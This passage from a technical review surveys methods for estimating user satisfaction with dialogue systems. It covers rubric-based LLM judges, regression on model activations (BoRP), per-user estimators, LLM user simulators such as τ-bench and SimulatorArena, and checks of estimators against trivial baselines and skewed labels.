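| Satisfied 1: the user thanks or praises the assistant | No |
| Satisfied 2: the user accepts the answer and builds on it | No |
| Satisfied 3: the assistant corrects its mistake and completes the request | Yes |
| Dissatisfied 1: the user has to repeat a detail | Yes |
| Dissatisfied 2: an answer ignores a stated requirement | Yes |
| Dissatisfied 3: the user gives up or asks for a person | No |

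Wang and colleagues used a SPUR-style prompt that has the model output the numbers of the matching rubric items, a verdict of satisfied or dissatisfied, its confidence and a one-sentence reason. Here it might output "dissatisfied", a confidence of 0.6 and the reason that the guest had to repeat the date. A developer can check each match and find the most common problems, which isn't possible with only a score of 3. But the rubric doesn't specify how much a successful correction should make up for the mistake.

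The rated conversations are needed only to write the rubric. After that, scoring takes one model call per conversation, as plain prompting does, but with a somewhat longer prompt. Splitting the judgement into yes-or-no questions should also reduce bunching, because the model no longer picks a point on a scale. The scores are still sensitive to wording, since a different sample of conversations can produce a different rubric.

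SPUR has done poorly when other teams tested it on single turns. Kim and colleagues found that it performed worse on USS than ASAP, a trained network, and suggest that a method for judging whole sessions may not suit single messages. Their own method, PRAISE, uses criteria that describe individual messages.

Wang and colleagues counted ratings of 1 to 3 as dissatisfied and reported an F1 of 0.30 for dissatisfied turns with the SPUR-style prompt. This was the best result among the judges given no information about the individual user. However, flagging every turn as dissatisfied would score about 0.27, based on the share of low ratings in their whole collection. All these judges ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a larger one might apply the rubric better.

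### Reading the score from the model's activations

BoRP (Bootstrapped Regression Probing) uses a regression to predict the satisfaction score from an LLM's hidden states, or activations, which are the vectors that each layer produces for every token as the LLM processes a text. The LLM therefore doesn't have to generate a score.

It starts by creating a rubric, because the people who will rate the training conversations need a common standard. Examples of very good and very bad conversations are useful for this but rare, so BoRP first searches for them in unrated logs. The LLM processes each conversation twice, once followed by a score of 5 and once by a score of 1. Subtracting one final hidden state from the other gives

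v = h(conversation + "5") − h(conversation + "1")

The conversation is the same in both, so most of the information about its topic should cancel out, leaving the difference between a good and a bad verdict. Sun and colleagues at Alibaba noticed that the vector tends to be longer for more satisfactory conversations, and that both very good and very bad ones lie far from the average vector. They combine the two patterns in a polarization index:

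PI = Z(length of v) × (distance of v from the average vector / mean distance)

Z normalises the vector's length in the same way as N in PARADISE. A conversation whose vector is two standard deviations longer than average and 1.5 times the usual distance from the centre has an index of 2 × 1.5 = 3. One whose vector is 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average and 1.4 times the usual distance away has an index of −1.5 × 1.4 = −2.1. Typical conversations have an index close to 0.

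Qwen3-Max then receives conversations from the two extremes, writes three draft rubrics and merges them into one, which experts review. The resulting rubric, called User Acceptance, describes how users react:

| Score | User's reaction |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clear praise or thanks |
| 4 | A related follow-up question, or clear approval after a poor start |
| 3 | No sign either way, or a random change of topic |
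| 2 | A correction, a repeated question, or a good start that ends badly |
| 1 | Insults, sarcasm or complete rejection |

The hotel dialogue would get a 2 because of the correction, but a 4 if the guest added "Great, thank you". A dialogue in which the guest left without a word after a wrong answer would get a 3.

Experts used the rubric to score 700 conversations and agreed with an alpha above 0.90. BoRP trains a partial least squares regression on these scores alone. The regression compresses the thousands of numbers in v into the five combinations that vary most closely with the experts' scores. To prevent the scores from bunching, BoRP trains on fewer of the typical conversations and repeats the unusual ones. Without this step, alpha fell from 0.80 to 0.62. It fell to 0.55 when BoRP instead used the combinations that vary most overall, whether or not they are related to satisfaction.

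The table compares BoRP with prompted models and with M-Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge text. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Method | Alpha with experts | Cost per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus (14B) | 0.49 | $34 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0.62 | $28 |
| Qwen3-Max, prompted | 0.73 | $124 |
| BoRP on Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | $4 |
| BoRP on Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | Not reported |

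The paper reports an alpha of 0.80 and a cost more than 30 times lower than that of Qwen3-Max, but for different versions. The cheaper version only matches Qwen3-Max. The cost difference may be larger than the paper claims, because at the listed prices $124 covers only Qwen3-Max's input. Including its output would bring the total to $160.

The researchers also compare BoRP and M-Prometheus on the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-14B, and attribute the gain from 0.49 to 0.69 to their approach. But M-Prometheus explains before it scores, which is the format that works worst for this model. Prompting for a score alone gave 0.57, so the gain over the best simple alternative is 0.12. BoRP also learned from the experts' scores, while the prompted models were given only the rubric. Better use of the scale cannot explain the whole advantage, though, because the linear correlation also rose, from 0.62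 to 0.81 on Qwen3-14B.

An alpha of 0.80 means that BoRP closely reproduces experts' ratings of visible reactions. No users rated these conversations, and a conversation in which a polite user thanks the assistant for a wrong answer gets a 5. The paper notes that the method may work less well for short conversations without feedback and for tasks that need careful reasoning, such as debugging code. BoRP also needs the model's hidden states, so a team cannot use it with a model available only through a company's API.

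BoRP can flag its own doubtful scores. The researchers trained a second regression on an earlier layer of the model and found that the final score was less accurate when the two regressions disagreed. A team can send those conversations to people or to a slower model.

Alibaba uses BoRP scores in A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a product. Its tests already used CUPED, a standard technique that removes the part of a result predictable from users' behaviour before the experiment. If ρ is the correlation between the earlier behaviour and the result, the remaining variance is (1 − ρ²) times the original. Replacing the previous satisfied-or-not measure with BoRP scores raised this correlation and cut the variance by a further 4.5%. The number of users a test needs is proportional to the variance, so a test that needed 1,000 users would now need about 955, a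 modest saving. The researchers say that BoRP detects small improvements that the old measure missed, but they give no example.

### Fitting the estimate to the individual user

These methods all give a conversation the same score regardless of who the user is. Wang and colleagues built an estimator that uses a person's past ratings. They recruited 115 people, who used an assistant in Chinese to plan meals, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill, and rated each reply from 1 to 5. To predict a person's ratings in one kind of task, an LLM first summarises that person's ratings in the other kinds.

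The summary, called a memory, includes the person's average rating, special requirements and preferred format. It also describes what separates a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for this person. Under the prompt, the model must work this out by comparing replies that got neighbouring ratings, and must not write descriptions that would fit anyone. To rate a new reply, the model first checks whether it reaches this person's threshold for a 4. If so, the model checks the threshold for a 5. Otherwise it chooses a rating from 1 to 3 according to how serious the faults are.

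The model's raw scores can still bunch together, so a calibration step ranks all its scores for one person and kind of task, then matches them to the distribution of that person's past ratings. For example, if someone has given 10% of replies a 3, 30% a 4 and 60% a 5, and the model scores ten new replies, the lowest-ranked becomes a 3, the next three become 4s and the top six become 5s.

The calibration requires a batch of replies, so it cannot be used to rate a single reply as it arrives. It also assumes that the person will be about as satisfied as before, so it would hide a real improvement in the assistant. To compare different assistants, Wang and colleagues use another version that adjusts every assistant's scores by the same reference ratings.

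The table gives results for 90 of these users and 6,474 replies. All the LLM judges used Qwen3-8B.

| Estimator | Rank correlation (ρ) | Weighted kappa | F1 for dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Prompt with examples | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Copying the user's rating of a similar past reply | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Memory and calibration | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

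Copying the user's rating of a similar past reply ranked replies almost as well as the full method did. Much of the gain in correlation probably comes from knowing which users rate generously and which rate strictly. The memory is more useful for finding dissatisfied turns. In a test with 20 of the users, adding it raised the F1 for dissatisfied turns from 0.05 to 0.35, and calibration raised it to 0.41. Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini increased the weighted kappa from 0.34 to 0.42 but barely changed the F1 (0.42). On a second dataset, in which users rated whole sessions, the gains from memory were smaller.

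The explanations are less reliable than the scores. The model attributes dissatisfaction to insufficient detail too often, and in one case it criticised a reply about an anniversary gift for not meeting requirements about travel and language learning that came from the person's other conversations.

A related method in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) has an LLM write a separate rubric for each user of a role-playing chatbot, based on 50 replies the user has rated. The LLM must separate rules that nearly everyone would agree with from those specific to the user. It must also interpret the user's reactions, since a correction may be a complaint from one person and a normal part of the game for another. Both methods need people to rate dozens of replies. Most users rate none, so the methods suit volunteer panels better than the general public.

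Estimating a group's preferences takes less data from each person than estimating an individual's. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara used 1,300 conversations in which one person emotionally supports another. The person seeking help rated the supporter's messages from 1 to 5 during the conversation. The researchers classed users as the "majority" if more than 60% of their ratings were a 4 or 5, and as the "minority" otherwise, with minority users accounting for 18.6% of conversations. Minority users gave a 4 or 5 to 44% of emotional replies, such as reassurance, but only 33% of practical ones, such as advice. For the majority, the figures were 94% and 91%.

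They trained the estimator in three stages:

1. GPT-4.1-mini received each conversation with its real rating and wrote an explanation of the user's intention, the supporter's strategy and how well they matched. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, then learned to produce such explanations and the rating.
2. The researchers made two copies of the model and assigned each user to the copy that predicted the user's dialogues better. They retrained each copy on its own users and repeated this ten times, so that one copy would specialise in the majority and the other in the minority.
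3. A final model received a reward of +1 for a correct rating and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for straying too far from the copy that matched the user's group.

With the second stage, the F1 for low ratings among minority users rose from 0.29 to 0.80 on the validation data, but the researchers reported the best of the ten rounds on that same data. Minority users also gave low ratings to between 56% and 67% of replies, depending on the type, so labelling every reply to them unsatisfactory would give an F1 between 0.72 and 0.80.

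The full method improved much less on the test data. Its best version had an average F1 of 0.61 over high and low ratings, compared with 0.53 for plain fine-tuned Llama. For low ratings alone, its F1 was 0.36, below the 0.40 that GPT-4.1-mini reached with a simple prompt and no training. A prompt with step-by-step instructions about intentions and strategies lowered GPT-4.1-mini's average F1 from 0.53 to 0.47, so here too, asking for more reasoning made the estimates worse.

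### Using behaviour as well as text

Users also react in ways that don't appear in the conversation. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes STaRS, a method that includes such reactions when estimating satisfaction with AI overviews, the generated summaries above search results. A similar method could work for dialogue.

STaRS describes in words how long the user viewed the AI overview and the search results, which results they clicked and what they searched for next. An LLM interprets each action as a positive, negative or neutral sign and predicts a rating from 1 to 5. The interpretation matters because the same action can have opposite meanings. Spending more than 30 seconds on a web page is usually a good sign in ordinary search, but after an AI overview it may mean the overview did not answer the question or made the user curious about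 something else.

The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding both correct ratings and correct interpretations of the most important actions. Without the second reward, the model could be rewarded for guessing the right rating after misinterpreting everything the user did. They tested STaRS on 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine and 554 from a laboratory study, all rated by the users themselves. STaRS predicted these ratings better than the existing methods they compared it with.

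A hotel company could use such signals too. If a guest receives a confirmation and immediately searches the same site for another room on Friday, they are probably dissatisfied, even if the last message was "OK".

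## Using simulated users to hold and rate the conversation

Recorded conversations show only how people reacted to the system they were using at the time, so a team that has changed its system needs new conversations for the estimator to rate. It can recruit people to hold them, or it can automate the whole evaluation with a user simulator. For example, one program can play a hotel guest and talk to a booking system, and then the same program or a separate LLM judge can rate the conversation.

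The resulting score is useful only if the simulator behaves like a user and rates the conversation much as a user would. A simulator can do only one of these well.

### Steps and choices

The evaluator first gives the simulator a goal, such as booking a single room for Friday for at most $120. The booking system has to learn this goal from the simulator's messages. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimulatorArena* that a system with all the information at the start could complete the task without talking to the user.

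The simulator also needs a persona, a description of what the user knows and how they write, which can be a single sentence or a long profile. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o extract a profile from each real conversation they had collected. A full profile covers the user's knowledge or preferences and more than 25 habits, such as message length, grammar mistakes and how the user gives feedback.

The simulator must also decide when to stop, usually by writing a special marker. Real users may stop because they have what they want or because they have lost patience, so *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) told a simulated shopper to quit if it became too annoyed. Researchers can check this decision by having people read the logs in the role of the user, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) did with nine annotators.

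The simulator, which has the goal and persona, can rate the conversation, or a judge can rate it from the transcript. *PRISM-X* (2026) separates errors in rating from errors in behaviour by having GPT-4o play a particular participant in two conditions. In the first, it ranked four assistants from transcripts of that person's own conversations. In the second, it held new conversations with the four assistants before ranking them. Errors in the first condition come from the rating alone, while errors in the second can also come from the conversation.

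Finally, the evaluator averages the ratings over conversations to get a score for the system. As with the PARADISE formulas, these averages can be useful even if the ratings of single conversations are inaccurate.

### From agendas to language models

In their 2021 paper on the USS dataset, Sun and colleagues review early simulators, including statistical ones, which choose the user's next action by probability, and agenda-based ones, which keep a stack of actions that the user still has to perform. The hotel guest's agenda might contain "give the date", "ask the price" and "say goodbye". If the system wrongly offers Saturday, a rule adds "reject the offer" and "repeat the date" to the top of the stack.

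Sun and colleagues instead proposed a model, P(a, s | U), that lets satisfaction influence the next action but does not write the message. An LLM can write the message, given only a goal and persona in ordinary language. However, a simulator that consists of a prompt usually has no separate record of how satisfied the simulated user should be, so any annoyance has to come from what the LLM has learned about how users generally behave.

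### τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), now a common test of customer-service agents, uses GPT-4 to simulate the customer. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent can read and change database records but has to follow a policy document.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should return the bottle and tell her that this saves $54.04, while the exchange would save $41.64.

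The score measures task success, not satisfaction. It is 1 if the final database matches the only correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 after breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

The simulator words its messages differently in each run, so repeating a task tests how consistent the agent is. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated probability that k runs would all succeed is

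pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a success rate of 0.75, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. A successor, τ²-bench, also lets the simulated user act through tools, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026).

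### How closely simulators behave like users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench with 451 people in place of the simulator. The participants role-played the customers in all 165 tasks, and 31 LLM simulators then did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The table compares the participants with GPT-4o as a simulator.

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
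|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The counts are approximate because they come from word lists and text patterns. Simulators also tended to give more details at once, opening with a name, email address and order number where a person might just ask for help with a return. Simulators rarely complained when something went wrong. These habits make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%.

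Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared success rates by difficulty. They ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customers in these 18 tasks. The researchers calculated a calibration error, which is the average gap between the success rates with people and with the simulator at each level of difficulty:

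ECE = Σ wᵢ · |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulatorᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i. The error was 15.1 percentage points for participants in the US. With people, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time with the simulator.

Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 10% chance of completing a task has a 59% chance of failing all five runs. The agent was therefore bound to complete some of the tasks at the 0% level occasionally, even in a new run with the same simulator. The overall success rates were close, at 45.2% with US participants and 50% with the simulator, but the simulator's rate is 50% because the researchers chose tasks evenly across the levels.

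Differences between groups are harder to explain this way, since the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. The GPT-4o agent's success rate over all 115 shop tasks also depended on the simulator. It was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

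Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those with simulators. A developer who studies only simulated failures would underestimate how often users misunderstand or leave something out. Some of the human errors may come from the role-play, though, because a participant can forget an instruction to return a bottle, while a real customer would remember wanting to return it.

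Simulated users also have no reason to lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an LLM sales agent and parents on a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a verified payment. Chen cut conversations off at several points, had an LLM write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one. A second LLM step rated both messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

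The simulated messages were on average 0.09 points closer to buying than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 points closer for those who did not. Among non-buyers, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 14% of the simulated ones. One real customer wrote "Busy" where the simulator asked about the price. The gap was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones were considering the purchase. An agent tested on simulated customers like these would seem better at selling than it is.

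Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient brought its average error close to zero (−0.04). Its messages were then 0.10 points too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, but even a perfect simulator would show this pattern, because it cannot predict who will pay. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. One then writes "Busy" and never pays, and the other asks about the price and pays. A simulator that writes each message half the time matches these customers as a group, but it looks too keen for the first and too reluctant for the second. The error averaged over all customers is better evidence, and the instruction reduced it.

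People also react to what the system says, and *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested whether simulators react the same way. Huang searched WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for replies in which the assistant clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user believed, then compared the user's next message with a simulated one. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant disagreed and 8.2% after it agreed. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

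Luna's reaction depended mostly on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another LLM. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, objected to the argument. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted differently to agreement and disagreement about as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often. Sonnet pushed back after 50% of disagreements, while the real users in the same conversations did so after 21%. An LLM assigned the labels in this study, so the percentages are less certain than the pattern.

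Developers often use a simulator to find out whether a new version of a system is worse, so Meshi and colleagues tested how simulators respond to a bad system. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes by chat in 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the tasks went to a recommender that the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful and confusing. Simulators trained on conversations with the good recommender then talked to the bad one. Like real shoppers, they showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, while a simulator that relied only on a prompt adapted less. However, all the simulators were easy to recognise. A trained classifier told real and simulated conversations apart with 99% accuracy, and a simple one that used only words and word pairs reached 92%.

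### How closely their ratings match users' own

In the τ-bench experiment, participants filled in a survey after each conversation, and Zhou and colleagues had LLMs answer the same questions. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher, but it rated task success 0.15 points lower. Models that wrote more like people did not give ratings more like theirs. Of the 16 models in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, but its writing style was the least like theirs.

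Participants' views of success often disagreed with τ-bench's database score. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a score of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a score of 1. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of scoring by fixed rules, which can reject a valid alternative solution. But customers can't see the database, so some participants were probably satisfied with a task that had failed.

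ConvApparel allows a more direct test of ratings because its participants reviewed their own conversations and marked how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn. Meshi and colleagues compared these ratings with those of an LLM judge and of people who had only read the conversations. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two sets of ratings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

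| Satisfaction ratings compared | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| LLM judge and the users | 0.165 |
| Outside readers and the users | 0.155 |
| LLM judge and outside readers | 0.579 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.165 means that the judge put about 58% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Like people, the judge rated the good recommender higher, but it exaggerated the difference. It agreed with outsiders much better than with users, as do many estimators trained on third-party ratings.

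SimulatorArena shows how much accuracy is lost by replacing human ratings with an LLM's, and how much by simulating the conversation. It has 909 conversations in which 107 crowdworkers used one of nine LLM assistants for maths tutoring or document writing, then rated the interaction from 1 to 10. The next table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and GPT-4o's.

| What GPT-4o rated | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
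|---|---|---|
| The real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Conversations held by a simulator with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Conversations held by a simulator without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that simulators with profiles are a practical alternative to human evaluation, at about ten cents per conversation instead of five to seven dollars. However, the correlations are limited evidence because each compares only 27 averages, one for each of nine assistants at each of three difficulty levels or with each of three document types. Each average includes about 17 conversations. Individual users' ratings are much less predictable. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point in 42% of pairs.

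The researchers also drew the profiles from the same conversations they used for comparison, so a simulated pupil had information about which concepts the real pupil had struggled with while talking to the assistant. A team testing a system on new users would not have this information.

The ratings also do little to distinguish good assistants. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction during document writing. A high rating from a person doesn't guarantee success either. Bodhwani and colleagues found that 12 of the 31 SimulatorArena conversations that people rated 8 or higher had failed.

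### Attempts to repair simulators

The easiest fix to try is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues wrote one for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found, then tested it on 50 tasks using their User-Sim Index. The index averages four scores for behaviour, one for the agent's success rates and one for ratings. People compared with one another score 92.7 out of 100, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The new prompt made some behaviours more realistic but lowered GPT-5-mini's index from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with prompts that limited politeness, which reduced calibration error for some of the groups the simulator had represented worst.

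Huang tried two other changes. Showing Luna real users' reactions to similar replies brought its amount of pushback closer to that of real users, but it still reacted the same way to agreement and disagreement. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, produced a realistic difference between the two. But that prompt named the behaviour under test, so Luna may simply have followed the instruction.

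Training a simulator on real conversations can make it more realistic than prompting does. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models on about 88,000 support chats from a telecommunications company. The models played both the customer and the support agent, and 16 volunteers compared the simulated chats with real ones. The volunteers rated the best model, which had only half a billion weights, almost as realistic as real customers, and a prompted GPT-4o-mini as the least realistic.

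GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, rated customers it had simulated 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and real customers 4.52. Realism should be rated separately from coherence, since real customers are often less coherent than an LLM. The judge in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) rated how user-like each message was, giving real messages an average of 4.07 out of 5 and LLM-written versions of them 2.94.

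Training can also make a simulator worse at pursuing a goal. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users. These models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below most of the general-purpose models, and one of them sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent also succeeded less often with these models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following instructions for complex roles.

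*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea that satisfaction should guide the simulated user's next message. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the system's last reply. It includes the user's thoughts, whether the reply followed the instruction, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a short summary of any feedback. After the Saturday offer, the simulated hotel guest might record "wrong day", a rating of 2 and "critique", and then write "I said Friday."

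Gemini 3.1 Pro generated such evaluations for about 130,000 WildChat conversations. Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters then learned to generate both the evaluations and the users' messages. The real users never gave these ratings, so the simulators learned to reproduce Gemini's estimates of how those users would have rated the conversations.

To compare the simulators' ratings with those of real users, Naous and colleagues had the simulators read the SimulatorArena conversations and rate each of the assistant's replies. They then averaged these ratings for each conversation and calculated the rank correlation between the averages and the users' ratings.

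| Simulator | Document writing | Maths tutoring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, prompted | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 4B, trained | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 12B, prompted | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 12B, trained | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 27B, prompted | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 27B, trained | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Training improved the ratings, mainly for document writing, but the gain on both tasks together is statistically significant only for the two smaller models. The prompted models improve with size, while the trained ones stay at a correlation of about 0.4, so a much larger model might do as well with only a prompt. These correlations are for single conversations, so they can't be compared with the 0.77 that Dou and colleagues calculated from averages. They leave most of the variation between users' ratings unexplained. People held these conversations, so the test covers only how the simulator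 rates.

To test behaviour, Naous and colleagues used WildChat conversations held out of the training data. The trained 12B model matched real users better than its prompted counterpart did on when to criticise the assistant (an F1 of 73 against 67). Its messages also resembled real ones much more closely in features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. A version trained to write only the rating before each message timed its criticism better still (76) and gave ratings closer to Gemini's, but its messages were less realistic.

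Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The team should report whether the systems rank the same with people as with simulators, and give separate results for behaviour, task success and ratings. Conversations used to improve the simulator should not be used to test it.

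## Testing an estimator against labelled dialogues and users' own ratings

An estimator can score any conversation with real or simulated users, so a team has to check how well its scores match people's ratings before using them to compare systems. One accuracy figure is not enough, because it can be high when the test set is imbalanced or when the raters never used the system. A fuller test has five steps.

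| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Score a trivial rule on the same data, such as always answering "satisfied" | An estimator that has learned only which rating is most common, or a cheap cue such as length |
| Measure how well people agree about the same conversations | Labels too uncertain for any estimator to match |
| Report recall and precision for dissatisfied cases | An estimator that misses the failures the team is looking for |
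| Test on domains and systems outside the training data | An estimator that has learned the habits of one corpus |
| Compare the estimates with ratings by the people who had the conversations | Mistakes that the estimator shares with outside raters |

### Trivial rules and agreement between people

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) reports both a trivial rule and a human comparison. Callers booked a flight for two people or changed one passenger's booking, in 20 versions of each task. They did each version once with a human agent and once with each of four AI voice systems, for a total of 200 conversations. Raters compared the conversations in pairs and chose the agent that did the task better and the one that sounded more human. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method matched the raters' choice.

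| Method | Better at the task | More human |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Choosing the shorter conversation | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Best LLM judge for each question | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| One rater compared with the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |

None of the nine LLM judge versions beat the length rule on the task, and only one beat it on humanness. Compared only with guessing, 64.7% would look like modest progress, and without the human figure it might also look like the most that anyone could expect. The judges were mostly open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

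The best trivial rule depends on the kind of conversation. Züfle and colleagues also used recordings of strangers whom researchers had asked to chat for at least 25 minutes, and for these, picking the longer conversation was the better guess. A team should therefore test both picking the longer conversation and picking the shorter one.

The agreement between two people is not a strict upper limit. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two annotators gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, ties included, while an LLM judge matched an annotator 59.0% of the time. This is possible because both annotators' ratings contain errors of their own, so comparing two people counts such errors twice. Suppose that every rating is an opinion shared by all raters plus an independent error. If two raters' scores correlate at r, an estimator that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly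 would correlate with one rater at √r, and with the average of n raters at

√(n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r))

The three raters' scores for the Pittsburgh bus calls had a correlation of 0.72. At that level of agreement, the highest correlation an estimator could be expected to reach is roughly 0.85 with one rater's scores and 0.94 with the average of all three.

An estimator's errors also tend to fall where annotators disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply, and all five agreed on about a quarter of them. An LLM judge's agreement with the label was 0.63 on those replies, 0.38 where three or four people agreed, and 0.34 where only two did. A team that removes disputed conversations from its test set will therefore report a better figure than it will see in use.

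### How label skew misled on CAUSE

The third step, recall for dissatisfied cases, matters most when there are few of them. Abolghasemi and colleagues reduced the USS ratings to two classes, counting 1 and 2 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied. Their MultiWOZ test set then had 811 satisfied turns and 40 dissatisfied ones. A BERT model trained on the rest of the corpus was 95.30% accurate, the same as always predicting "satisfied" (811 of 851). Its average recall over the two classes was exactly 50%, so it had predicted "satisfied" for every turn.

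The researchers wanted a test set with more failures, so they had GPT-4 rewrite the system's last reply in each dialogue to reverse the label. In the hotel dialogue, for example, GPT-4 might replace a correct confirmation for Friday with a question about which city the guest wants. Annotators then rated the rewritten dialogues, which were mixed with the originals. The researchers kept only the rewrites whose labels the annotators confirmed as reversed, 64% for MultiWOZ and 80% for SGD.

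This left 543 rewritten MultiWOZ dialogues, 524 dissatisfying and 19 satisfying. BERT again classified every dialogue as satisfying, so its accuracy was 3.50% (19 of 543). The next table compares BERT with ASAP, the network that keeps a history of its own estimates, and with two open language models of 7 billion weights each, Zephyr and Mistral. The researchers gave Zephyr and Mistral a definition of each class and a few labelled examples, but did not train them further.

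| MultiWOZ accuracy | Original replies (851) | Rewritten replies (543) | Both together (1,394) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfied" | 95.30% | 3.50% | 59.54% |
| BERT | 95.30% | 3.50% | 59.54% |
| ASAP | 94.95% | 4.24% | 59.61% |
| Zephyr | 73.80% | 88.95% | 79.70% |
| Mistral | 80.14% | 82.32% | 80.99% |

BERT behaves the same way in all three columns, so the difference between 95% and 4% comes entirely from the test sets. The language models score 15 and 21 points below the trivial rule on the original set, but far above it on the rewritten set and the mixture. Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude that few-shot language models are more robust than trained networks to a growing share of dissatisfied dialogues, and they attribute the networks' collapse to skewed training data.

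Counting the dissatisfied turns that each model found gives a different result. The paper does not list these counts, but they can be calculated from the accuracy and average recall it reports.

| Dissatisfied turns found | MultiWOZ, original (40) | MultiWOZ, rewritten (524) | SGD, original (76) | SGD, rewritten (731) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| ASAP | 19 | 14 | 22 | 28 |
| Zephyr | 15 | 465 | 11 | 610 |
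| Mistral | 12 | 429 | 10 | 536 |

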